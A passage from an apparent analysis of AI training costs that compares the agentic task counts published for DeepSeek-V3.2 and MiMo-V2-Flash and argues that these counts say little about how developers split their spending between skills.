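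The developers of the leading closed models publish little about how they combine skills, and even less about what they pay for training environments in each area. The large sums that Burnham cites to support the "contingent" explanation don't show how developers divide their spending between reasoning, coding and agentic skills.

Two of the open developers do publish the number of agentic tasks they used:

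| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Software and command-line work | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | not listed |

Search makes up 59% of DeepSeek's tasks and 47% of Xiaomi's, but task counts are a poor guide to cost. A search task needs a question, an answer and web access. A software task needs a working copy of a repository with all its dependencies, and Xiaomi's automatic system for setting these up succeeded only 70% of the time. DeepSeek had a model build the 1,827 environments for its general tasks, so even the number of environments is little help in estimating what a developer bought.

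*GLM-5* reports that Zhipu AI developed mathematics and science questions with annotation companies, including some designed for a model with tools, but it doesn't give the cost. DeepSeek puts V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, without breaking that figure down by skill.
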